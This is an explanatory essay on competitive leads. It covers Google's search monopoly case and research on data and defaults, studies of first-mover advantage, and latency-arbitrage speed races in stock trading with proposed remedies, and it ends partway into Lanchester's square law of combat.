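Google handles about 90 per cent of web searches worldwide. It may owe this to better results, the data it has accumulated from past searches, its advertising income, or being the default search engine on most phones and browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising. He described these factors as parts of one feedback loop, in which more searches bring more data, the data improve the results and attract more users, and advertising income from those users pays for default placement, which brings more searches.

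The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) defends the ruling and gives many of the court's figures. Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, which Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Advertisers divide their budgets roughly by market share, so a search engine with few users earns little from ads and has little to spend on improvement.

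In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks for default placement, almost four times all its other search costs. About half of American queries came through the default placements covered by these agreements, and another fifth came through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded. The court found that the payments also deterred new competitors. Apple, which received $20 billion in 2022, had good reason not to build its own search engine. Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google executive, built an index and a ranking system but closed within four years of its launch.

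Google defends its lead on quality, arguing that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the search engine that gave their users the best experience (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). Better results do seem to explain how Google first got ahead. According to Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Yahoo led the market in the 1990s and sorted websites by hand, while Google originally ranked pages by the links between them. Google began to use click records only in 2001, and by 2003 it led the market. It was neither first nor ahead in data when it started to win, but it is harder to explain what has kept it ahead since.

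### Do more data still improve the results?

Klein and colleagues tested the value of data with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in April 2020. Cliqz ran 5,000 queries with the same algorithm, varying the share of its past search data it used from 0.1 to 100 per cent. More than 550 assessors rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. They also rated Google's and Bing's results, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

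Cliqz's results for popular queries stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data, and were about as good as Google's. Its results for rare queries were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Each of these rare queries appeared only about once a week in Cliqz's records, but together they made up 74 per cent of the traffic. The value of more data levels off separately for each query, so a small search engine can have plenty of data for popular queries but too little for most searches.

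The experiment can't show how much of the gap would close with more data, because Google may also have a better algorithm or a fuller index for rare queries. It probably understates the effect of data in one respect, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Bing, a much larger search engine. For a year they followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and estimated how the share of people who clicked the top result changed as searches accumulated. Each doubling of the data added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points to that share, almost regardless of the starting point. If Bing had Google's data, the share would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

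This is a logarithmic curve, so each doubling of data adds the same amount of quality. A leader that always has eight times its rival's data stays three doublings ahead, and its lead in quality stays the same however much both collect. A start-up with a thousandth of Google's data would be ten doublings behind, or four to five points if the curve holds that far. Having less data than Google can therefore be a serious obstacle for a firm like Cliqz but a minor one for Bing. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it requires strong assumptions. The main one is that more data affects clicks only by changing which results appear and in what order.

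### Paying people to change search engine

Better results help a search engine grow only if people notice them and switch. To measure how readily people do, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches for about two months through a browser extension. They analysed the 1,461 who met their conditions and stayed to the end. Of these, 96 per cent mainly used Google. The table shows how the Google users responded, including those who declined an offer of money.

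| What the researchers did | Bing's share at first | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|
| Showed them how to change their bookmarks (the control group) | 1% | 1% |
| Asked which search engine they wanted as their default | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 73% | 40% |

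When a survey asked Google users to choose a search engine, almost none switched, so the effort of changing a setting explains little of Google's share. Using Bing for two weeks made a much larger difference. Of the people who accepted $10 to try it, a third chose to keep it when the payments ended, and two-thirds of those who stayed and answered an exit survey said it was better than they had expected. Bing users who tried Google did not change their minds similarly, presumably because they already knew Google.

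The last group shows the effect of a default. Nobody reminded these people to switch back, and after a month 40 per cent of their searches still went to Bing. In the exit survey, 38 per cent of those who had stayed said they preferred Bing, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much trouble. Free multihoming does not keep a market open if people don't do it. Searching on both engines is free, but before the study its Google users had made about 98 per cent of their searches on Google.

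Unfamiliarity may also explain why a large investment in Bing had so little effect. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI and added a version of ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, but Klein and colleagues note that worldwide market shares hardly changed through September 2024. They see this as a sign that a better algorithm can't make up for missing data. The American experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that most Google users never tried the improved product.

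### How much of Google's share does quality explain?

Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate what would happen if everyone knew the quality of both search engines, paid attention and could switch without effort. Most people would still prefer Google, but its share of American desktop searches, counting only Google and Bing, would fall from 89 per cent to 76, and Bing's would more than double.

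Many Google users prefer it to Bing only slightly. An offer of $1 for two weeks moved 31 per cent of Google users' searches to Bing, although even $25 moved only 74 per cent. The median Chrome user would want about $3.20 to switch. A modest preference shared by most people gives Google most of the market because each person picks one search engine and Google is free, so a rival can't attract them by charging less. Microsoft does offer rewards worth up to $10 a month, and 66 per cent of the Bing users in the study gave these rewards as a reason for using it.

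The 76 per cent is the share Google would keep at its present quality. It does not show what share Google would have earned without the defaults, because past dominance may have funded some of that quality and accustomed people to the way Google presents results. The estimate also excludes phones, where changing a default may be harder.

The same study indicates how strong the feedback loop is. For some of the people who agreed to try Bing, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Clicks on the top link fell by 15 percentage points, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, too little to rule out chance. If market share changes in proportion to click rate, the 1.3 points that Google's data would add to Bing's click rate would raise its share by about 0.3 points. Even if the reversal actually reduced Bing's share by nine points, the largest drop consistent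 with the results, the gain would be less than one point.

A lead in users can keep growing by itself only if each extra user improves the product enough to attract at least one more. Between Google and Bing, the loop from data to quality to users is far too weak for that. The study did not measure the effect of advertising income, which pays for default placement. It also does not cover very small rivals, whose investors may stay away because they expect Google to use its larger store of data to copy any improvement quickly and cheaply.

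Three of the five researchers once worked at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the data from Bing.

### The remedies and the appeals

In his remedies opinion of 2 September 2025, Judge Mehta found that Google's agreements had "significantly contributed" to its monopoly but were not its only cause, and he declined to calculate how much of Google's scale they explained. He barred exclusive default agreements and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results. Some companies that offer generative AI products also qualify.

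The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome. The government had also asked him to ban payments for being the default search engine, but he let Google keep paying as long as its partners can change the default every year. The Department of Justice points out that he expected distributors to stay with Google because it can pay the most.

Allcott and colleagues had simulated several possible remedies, with the feedback from data to quality included:

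| Change | Google's share | Effect on users, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing becomes the default everywhere | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing is the default at first, and users choose later | 74.2% | +$0.06 |

Sharing data has almost no effect in this simulation, because it improves Bing's results only slightly and users hardly respond. Making Bing the default moves the most searches, but it leaves many inattentive people with a search engine they like less. Delaying the choice until people have tried Bing lowers Google's share slightly more than removing every obstacle to switching would. The simulation covers only Google and Bing, and Cliqz's experience still suggests that data sharing may help a small search engine more.

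Nobody has yet been able to observe the result. The final judgment came on 5 December 2025, and the remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google had still not had to hand over any data by May, because a technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the rules on who qualifies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since told the court that the government's proposed measures go beyond the court's order.

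Google appealed against the monopoly ruling and the remedies in January 2026. The government and a group of states filed their own appeal on 3 February, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026), and are again seeking a ban on payments for defaults. They argue that waiting is risky because Google could use its monopoly profits to shut out new AI products that might threaten its position. Both sides have asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. As of 21 October, when the government filed its final brief, the court had not set a date for arguments.

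## First movers and fast followers

A first mover, or pioneer, is the first company to sell a new kind of product. A fast follower enters soon afterwards and learns from the pioneer. Google was not the first search engine, yet many managers and investors still expect the first mover to win its market.

### Advantages on both sides

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes three ways a pioneer can benefit from starting early. It may lead in technology, because it holds a patent or has had more practice at making the product cheaply. It may acquire scarce inputs, such as the best sites or a mineral deposit. Its customers may also face switching costs, for instance because they have trained their staff to use its product. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects.

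Followers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's research and on the money it spends explaining the product to buyers. They can also wait to see which design customers want. A change in technology or demand may give them an opening, as it did for rivals of Docutel, an early maker of cash machines, when banks began to need computer systems for electronic transfers. The pioneer may also respond slowly, because it has invested in the old equipment or fears that a new product will take sales from its existing one.

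A pioneer can also move before its suppliers are ready. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) describes a study of the machines that print circuits onto computer chips. These machines need masks and light-sensitive coatings from other companies. Firms that moved first to a new generation of machines did badly when those suppliers had not yet solved their own technical problems.

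### The missing failures

Early studies found that pioneers did very well. Many of these studies used a database called PIMS, in which pioneers of consumer goods had an average market share of 29 per cent, early followers 17 per cent and late entrants 12 per cent. But PIMS covered only surviving businesses, so pioneers that had failed did not lower the average. Businesses also classified themselves, and 52 per cent called themselves "one of the pioneers", including some that competed directly with each other.

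Success can easily change who people think came first. In 1967 a business magazine called Howard Johnson's the pioneer of restaurant franchising, a title most people would now give to McDonald's. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007) found in experiments that people's belief in the advantage of moving first is hard to change, even when they have business experience.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, avoided both problems by using sources written while each market was young. They used 450 articles and 125 books to identify the first company to sell in each of 36 product categories. They also identified the "early leader", the company with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

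| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market around 1990 | 11% | 53% |

The surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 per cent. Counting the 47 per cent that failed as zero lowers the average to about 10 per cent (0.53 × 19 ≈ 10). The early leaders' share of 28 per cent is close to what PIMS reported for pioneers, which suggests that many of the businesses PIMS classed as pioneers were successful followers.

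Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. The companies that led around 1990 entered an average of 20 years after the pioneer, or 11 years in the post-war categories. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers, and Trommer's Red Letter sold light beer 14 years before Miller Lite. In the post-war categories, the typical pioneer led for only five years, often while sales were still small.

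Golder and Tellis chose some of the categories to favour pioneers, so the sample was not random. These were seven markets with a famous pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. Even in these markets, only two of the seven true pioneers still led.

### The case for pioneers

The comparison with early leaders is unfair to pioneers because Golder and Tellis picked the early leaders for their success. Their 8 per cent failure rate therefore doesn't show how often ordinary followers fail. The pioneers' 47 per cent failure rate isn't unusual, since Lieberman and Montgomery cite several studies in which most companies that entered a market eventually failed.

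A fairer test is whether pioneers lead more often than other entrants do. Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 categories, or ten per category. If the leader were picked at random from ten brands, the pioneer would lead 10 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly what they found. But many markets had more than ten entrants. About 30 companies already made copying machines when Xerox began selling its own in 1959, and with 30 equal entrants, each would have about a 3 per cent chance of leading. So being first may be better than any other single place in the order of entry, even though the pioneer usually loses to one of its many followers.

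Defenders also dispute how Golder and Tellis defined markets. Golder and Tellis treated Xerox as a follower because 3M had sold copiers since 1950. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they regard as a separate market. Reclassifying Xerox would raise the proportion of pioneers that still led from four in 36 to five in 36, or 14 per cent. Golder and Tellis reply that if researchers can keep narrowing the market, every leader becomes a pioneer of something and nobody can test the theory.

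Most later research still finds that pioneers have an advantage, at least in market share. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) reports that a 1997 review by VanderWerf and Mahon found support for a first-mover advantage in 54 of 66 tests. The advantage appears even in money market funds, which are easy to copy. The first fund of a given type had an average market share of 29 per cent, the second 19 per cent and the third 6 per cent.

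But the same review found that studies were much more likely to find an advantage for pioneers if they measured success by market share. A pioneer starts with the whole market, so it will have a large share for a while whether or not it succeeds. When VanderWerf and Mahon excluded those tests and others with several questionable designs, they found no advantage, as UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports.

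The evidence on profit is mixed. Boulding and Christen (2003) found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, because their costs were higher. Pioneering could still be worthwhile overall, since earlier profits are worth more. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, an extra dollar a year for 13 years is worth $7.10 today, while losing a dollar every year after that costs $2.90. However, the study used PIMS, so it too left out pioneers that had failed.

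It is also hard to separate the effect of entering a market first from the quality of the companies that enter first. A company may be first because it has excellent engineers, and with those engineers it might have done just as well entering second.

### What imitation costs and how long it takes

A pioneer's lead lasts until somebody can copy the product. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) collected figures on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. According to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, imitating a product cost on average 65 per cent as much as developing the original and took 70 per cent as long. Nobody had yet imitated 14 of the products, so for those the researchers relied on the innovators' estimates.

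Suppose a product takes the pioneer five years and $100 million to develop. A follower that starts work on the day of the launch would need, on average, three and a half years and $65 million. If it learns of the project and starts work two years before the launch, the pioneer would have the market to itself for only a year and a half. For about half of the products studied, imitation either took less than 40 per cent of the original development time or exceeded it.

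In this example the follower saves $35 million, so the pioneer comes out ahead only if it earns more than $10 million a year during its three and a half years alone on the market (ignoring interest, and assuming both do equally well afterwards). If the product has only an even chance of success, and nobody can tell until it is on sale, the follower can wait and spend nothing on a failure. The pioneer then needs about $39 million a year from a successful product to do better than the follower on average.

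Patents gave innovators limited protection. Competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. Companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent, but by about 30 per cent for drugs, which are otherwise easy to analyse and copy. Know-how was sometimes a better defence. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had experience with related products that its rivals lacked. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) likewise starts from evidence that patents don't effectively protect most innovations, so innovators must recover their investment during their lead time.

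Experience does not keep competitors out forever, though. Lieberman found that late entrants got into 39 chemical industries, despite strong learning effects, because production technology spread. Competitors also enter sooner than they used to. In a study of 46 major innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

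### The pace of technology and the pace of the market

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that the value of entering early depends on how fast the technology and the market are changing. Lieberman and Montgomery summarise their framework, which has four cases:

| | Market changes slowly | Market changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | A lasting lead is possible (Scotch tape) | A lasting lead is possible if the pioneer can serve all the new customers (sewing machines) |
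| **Technology changes fast** | A lead is unlikely, even briefly (digital cameras) | A brief lead is possible, but a lasting one is unlikely (personal computers) |

The pioneer can match most of what followers offer when technology changes slowly. But fast change lets a follower enter with a better product, and what the pioneer learned about the old one loses its value.

Some of the framework's examples have the same problem as the early studies. Singer, the long-time leader in sewing machines, entered in 1851, two years after four other companies. Zawya's *First mover truths* (2005), which presents the same argument, names Gillette in safety razors and Sony in personal stereos as successful first movers, but in Golder and Tellis's records, Gillette entered 27 years after a razor called Star, and Sony entered nine years after Panasonic.

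There is better evidence for the framework's prediction about technology. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* covers 36 product categories and finds that pioneers had smaller shares and failed more often where later technology was much better than the original. Pioneers did better where customers wanted variety than where customers wanted quality. A better product can take the whole market if everyone agrees on which is best, but if tastes differ, the pioneer can keep the customers who like its version.

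Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European markets from 1998 to 2008, when networks moved from second-generation (2G) to third-generation (3G) technology. The change reduced the first movers' advantage in market share and profit.

Fast market growth also reduced their advantage in market share, which is hard to reconcile with the framework, under which pioneers should do well in fast-growing markets. One reason is that existing customers soon become a small part of the total. If the number of customers doubles every year, those who signed up in the first year make up only an eighth of the market three years later. But a study of companies in China found that pioneers gained more market share in fast-growing industries, so the effect of growth remains unsettled.

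### Telephones, personal computers and memory chips

The Bell company began selling telephones in 1877, and its successor AT&T still led the American market more than a century later. The basic technology changed slowly while the number of users grew, conditions under which Suarez and Lanzolla expect a capable pioneer to keep its lead. But Bell's early start was not enough by itself. Golder and Tellis point out that it came to dominate only after settling a patent dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, to which it agreed to pay 20 per cent of its revenues for 17 years. Bell's patents gave it an advantage that a much larger rival could not simply buy elsewhere.

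The technology and market for personal computers both changed fast. MITS sold the first one in 1975, Apple and dozens of other companies followed, and IBM entered in 1981 and took the lead. MITS had sold mainly to hobbyists and had no advantage with the offices that would soon buy most of the machines. IBM already supplied many of those offices and had the sales force to reach them. IBM could not keep its lead either, because it bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, and other manufacturers could buy both too.

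Fast technological change can help leaders as well as followers. Samsung was a latecomer to memory chips, but once it had caught up, it entered each new generation before its rivals. With few competitors at first, it could charge high prices, and it invested the profits in the next generation. Lieberman and Montgomery note that new generations of an existing product are usually more predictable than a wholly new product, so an established company can build on what it already knows. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered minicomputers, but that experience did not help it in the same way when customers moved to personal computers. An assessor should therefore ask how soon the next change in technology will come and whether it will build on the leader's skills or replace them.

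### What a time lead can secure

A head start is worth most when the leader can use it to secure something a later entrant cannot buy, such as the only suitable site or a long contract for a scarce material. Money often doesn't give the leader this kind of advantage, because an established rival may have plenty of its own. Know-how does so only while the leader can keep it secret, and Mansfield found in 1985 that detailed information about new products and processes usually leaked within about a year.

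Customers meet the test if leaving would be expensive, for example because they would have to retrain their staff. Familiarity can also keep them. In the Norwegian city of Trondheim, the first discount grocery chains kept an advantage over later ones although the shops were essentially alike. But a rival with a better product can overcome familiarity. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of freeze-dried coffee, where Taster's Choice overtook the pioneer, Maxim, by finding a better position in the market.

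How long a lead must be to matter also depends on what the first mover is trying to secure. One day can be enough to claim a patent or buy the only suitable site. Winning over and training many customers takes years, so a rival that arrives six months later will find most of them still undecided.

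## Speed races in financial trading

On an electronic stock exchange, a lead of a few millionths of a second can determine who makes a profit. Firms that use computers to trade at this speed are called high-frequency traders.

### How a posted price becomes a prize

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists traders' offers to buy or sell, with their prices and quantities. Firms called market makers post both kinds of offer all day and earn the spread, which is the difference between the two prices. Suppose a share is worth $50.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at $49.99 and to sell 1,000 at $50.01. Each customer then pays the market maker one cent a share for the convenience of trading with it.

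Now public news raises the share's value to $50.06. The news may be just a price change on another exchange. The offer to sell at $50.01 is now stale, and anyone who buys all 1,000 shares gains $50 at the market maker's expense. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms send messages to accept it. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the first message succeeds and the rest fail. Traders call buying at a stale price sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay before a message arrives.

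*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) showed that firms can profit from public news even if they all see it at the same instant and have the same equipment, because the exchange still has to put one message first. If ten such firms compete, including the market maker, each has a one in ten chance of being first. The market maker therefore loses $50 nine times out of ten, an average of $45 per race, and each of the other nine firms gains $5 on average.

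The market maker will keep posting prices only if customers pay it enough to cover its losses and match the $5 a race it could make by sniping other firms' offers instead. Together, these come to $50 a race. If customers trade 5,000 shares between one race and the next, that is one cent a share, which is what the market maker charges in the example. Customers therefore pay for the whole prize, regardless of how many firms compete for it.

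### Faster trading, same profits

Budish and colleagues measured these profits for a pair of investments that track the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract traded in Chicago and an exchange-traded fund traded near New York. Over a minute the two prices move together almost perfectly, but over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second) their movements are nearly unrelated, because a change in one takes time to reach the other. In the meantime a fast firm can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. The researchers estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

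In 2005 the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds, and by 2011 it lasted only 7. The typical profit per opportunity hardly changed over those years, apart from a rise during the financial crisis, even though competition normally reduces profits. The size of the profit depends on how far news moves the price, which faster traders don't affect, so they only raise the speed a firm needs to win. Budish and colleagues conclude that market design causes the speed race, because exchanges trade continuously and process messages one by one.

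Firms have spent heavily to be first. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area for an estimated $300 million. It cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links had cut it to about 8, because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) lists other efforts to gain speed, including undersea cables, trading programs built into hardware, sites next to exchanges or on their roofs, and a plan for dedicated satellite links.

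On a link that takes 4 milliseconds one way, a firm that arrives 4 microseconds (millionths of a second) before its rival is only 0.1 per cent faster, but it takes the entire profit.

This spending only improves a firm's speed relative to its rivals. Suppose each of the ten firms can buy a faster link for $1 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race. Once all ten have it, each again wins a tenth of the races, the prizes are the same as before, and together the firms are $10 million a year worse off. No firm can safely cancel its link, because it would then lose every race. Here too, the spending uses up the prize. In the model of Budish and colleagues, firms keep entering until their total spending on speed equals the total profit from sniping.

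The benefit of faster links is that prices reflect news sooner, but a few milliseconds can hardly matter to someone who holds shares for years. There is also some evidence that the fastest links make trading more expensive for everyone else. Rain and snow disrupt microwave signals, and Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) found that trading costs fell when bad weather between Chicago and New York took away the fastest firms' advantage.

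### Counting the races

Ordinary market data record only completed trades and successful cancellations, so they show who won a race but not who lost, or even that there was a race. With help from Britain's financial regulator, where two of them worked, Aquilina and colleagues obtained all the messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. There were roughly 2.2 billion messages, including those for failed attempts to trade or cancel.

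They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel an offer for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages had to be so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Chance alone would bring two relevant messages that close together one to four times a day.

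The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day, yet races accounted for 22 per cent of FTSE 100 trading volume. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because the exchange's systems happened to pass the later one along faster.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, but none won consistently. The most successful firm won 21 per cent of races and was the first loser in another 18 per cent. The second won 18 per cent and lost 27. The six were evidently so close in speed that small differences and luck decided which of them won, while nearly all other firms were too slow to compete. A firm slightly slower than these six would have gained little from being faster than the rest.

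The outsiders also bore much of the cost. They had posted 58 per cent, by value, of the offers taken in races, but took only about 20 per cent themselves. Market makers managed to cancel their offers in time in only a tenth of races.

The average race was worth about £2, and roughly a fifth lost money because the price moved back, but the total was large. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage works like a tax of about 0.005 per cent on other trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and that removing it would lower investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. The tax is negligible for households, but a fund that trades £10 billion a year would pay about £500,000.

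About $5 billion a year is estimated to be at stake in speed races across the world's stock markets. Estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. These figures are extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, so they are only a rough guide to the worldwide total. They leave out futures, currencies, bonds and options.

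### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges replace continuous trading with auctions held at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval, treat them as simultaneous, and carry out trades at the one price that balances supply and demand.

In the earlier example, nine firms want to pay $50.01 for a share worth $50.06. In an auction, arriving first no longer gets a firm the share, so the firms compete on price instead and bid it up to about $50.06. The market maker who posted the offer then sells at a fair price and loses nothing.

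Speed would still help if news broke so late in an interval that only the fastest firm had time to respond. A 10-microsecond lead would matter only if the news arrived within one particular 10-microsecond stretch of a 100,000-microsecond interval, which would happen with one piece of news in 10,000. For a share with 537 races a day, that would be about once every 19 trading days.

One objection to auctions is that everybody has to wait and nobody knows the exact price beforehand. A tenth of a second makes no difference to a person, but it could to a firm that needs to buy in one market and sell in another at the same moment. Also, if only one exchange switched to auctions, prices could move elsewhere while its orders waited, and traders in a hurry would go to exchanges that still traded continuously.

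Exchanges also have little reason to make the change themselves. According to a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, Budish has argued that they make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would destroy demand for its own products.

### Speed bumps

The American exchange IEX instead uses a speed bump. Every incoming order passes through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds (*Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Eleventh Circuit, 2026).

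The coil delays everyone equally, so on its own it would not change who arrives first. It works because IEX also runs software that watches prices on other exchanges and cancels or reprices offers that are about to become stale. News takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. Even on the fastest route, a sniper's order would need at least 535 microseconds to travel and get through the coil (185 + 350), which usually gives IEX's software time to act.

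The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, let IEX open a stock exchange on this model in 2016. In 2020 it allowed IEX to use the same technology for orders that everyone can see, and in September 2025 it approved a new IEX exchange for options. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Sniping may be a worse problem for options than for shares, because a change in one share's price can make the quoted prices of hundreds or thousands of options stale at once.

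Citadel Securities, a trading firm that accounts for about 30 per cent of US trading in options on shares, went to court to stop the new exchange. It had told the SEC that IEX was proposing an "unprecedented quote-canceling scheme" (Perera, *Citadel Securities Asks 11th Circ. To Scope SEC's IEX Order*, 2025). At the hearing, its lawyer said the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants" (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny*, 2026).

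This objection has some merit. The software protects whoever posted the offer, usually a professional market maker, and it could withdraw an offer just before an ordinary investor's order arrives. How often that happens depends on how well the software predicts price changes, and Citadel disputed its accuracy. Both Citadel and IEX have an interest in the outcome, since IEX attracts customers by promising to protect them from sniping.

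The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all of Citadel's arguments on 29 May 2026. Another appeals court had rejected Citadel's challenge to the 2020 rule in 2022. Both courts ruled on whether the SEC acted lawfully, not on how much speed bumps save investors. The Eleventh Circuit did say that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage, but this seems to be the worldwide estimate for shares by Aquilina and colleagues, so it is weak evidence about American options. IEX pointed out that spreads on options had almost doubled in a decade, though sniping may not be the only reason.

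The ruling allowed the options exchange to open later in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026). OCC (2026), a clearing house that settles options trades, announced in October that it would serve the new exchange.

Another rule change could work against speed bumps. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reports that in June the SEC proposed to rescind a rule that stops exchanges from executing trades at prices worse than the best one displayed elsewhere. Without the rule, traders could more easily bypass a slower exchange even when it had the best price.

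### How the rules set the value of a lead

The same lead can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the exchange's rules. Suppose firms A and B race for the stale offer in the example, A always arrives 10 microseconds before B, and the market maker is too slow to cancel.

| Rule | A's average profit per race | B's average profit per race |
|---|---|---|
| Messages handled in order of arrival | $50 | nothing |
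| The same, after a random delay of up to one millisecond for each message | $25.50 | $24.50 |
| An auction every tenth of a second | half a cent | nothing |
| Stale offers repriced before orders arrive | nothing | nothing |

The random delay cuts A's chance of winning from 100 per cent to 51, so A has much less reason to pay for a faster link. But the $50 prize remains, so customers still pay for it and firms will look for other ways to win it. They could, for instance, send many copies of each message in the hope that one draws a short delay. The auction and the repricing software remove nearly all of the prize, so firms have little left to compete for by any method.

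Even under the first rule, A's lead does not grow. Later wins are worth no more than earlier ones, and winning one race does not make A's next message arrive sooner. A can spend its profits on better equipment, but any rival with access to money can buy better equipment too. There is also a limit to how much speed they can buy, since no signal travels faster than light and the best microwave links are already close to that speed.

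The total prize is also limited by how far prices jump and how many shares are on offer at the old price. Several nearly equal firms can therefore stay in business for years as they compete in thousands of small races.

Changing the rules requires someone with the authority to do so. A stock exchange has an operator and a regulator, and a company can redesign its own bonus scheme, but countries at war have no organiser who could make a small military lead count for less.

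## Combat and Lanchester's laws

Unlike a trader, who is no faster after winning a speed race, an army can extend its lead during a battle, because the enemy soldiers it kills can no longer shoot back. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described this process with a pair of equations. They imply that an army slightly larger than its enemy may win with nearly half its soldiers or hardly any of them alive, depending on how the two sides fight.

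### The square law

Suppose every soldier can see and shoot at every enemy. One army has A soldiers, who each kill a enemies per hour, and the other has B soldiers, who each kill b. Each army then loses soldiers at a rate that depends on the size and quality of the other:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

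aA² − bB² = constant

This is the square law. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) calls aA² and bB² the fighting strengths of the two armies. The difference between them never changes sign, so if both armies fight to the end, the one with the greater fighting strength wins.

With 1,000 soldiers against 900 of equal quality, the constant is 1,000² − 900² = 190,000. When the smaller army has nobody left, A² must still equal 190,000, so the larger army has about 436 survivors. It has lost 564 soldiers and killed 900.

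The larger army suffers most of its losses early. It loses about 370 soldiers while killing the first 450 enemies, but only about 190 while killing the rest. When half the enemies are dead, its advantage has grown from 1.11:1 to 1.39:1, and when 100 enemies remain, it has more than four soldiers for each of them.

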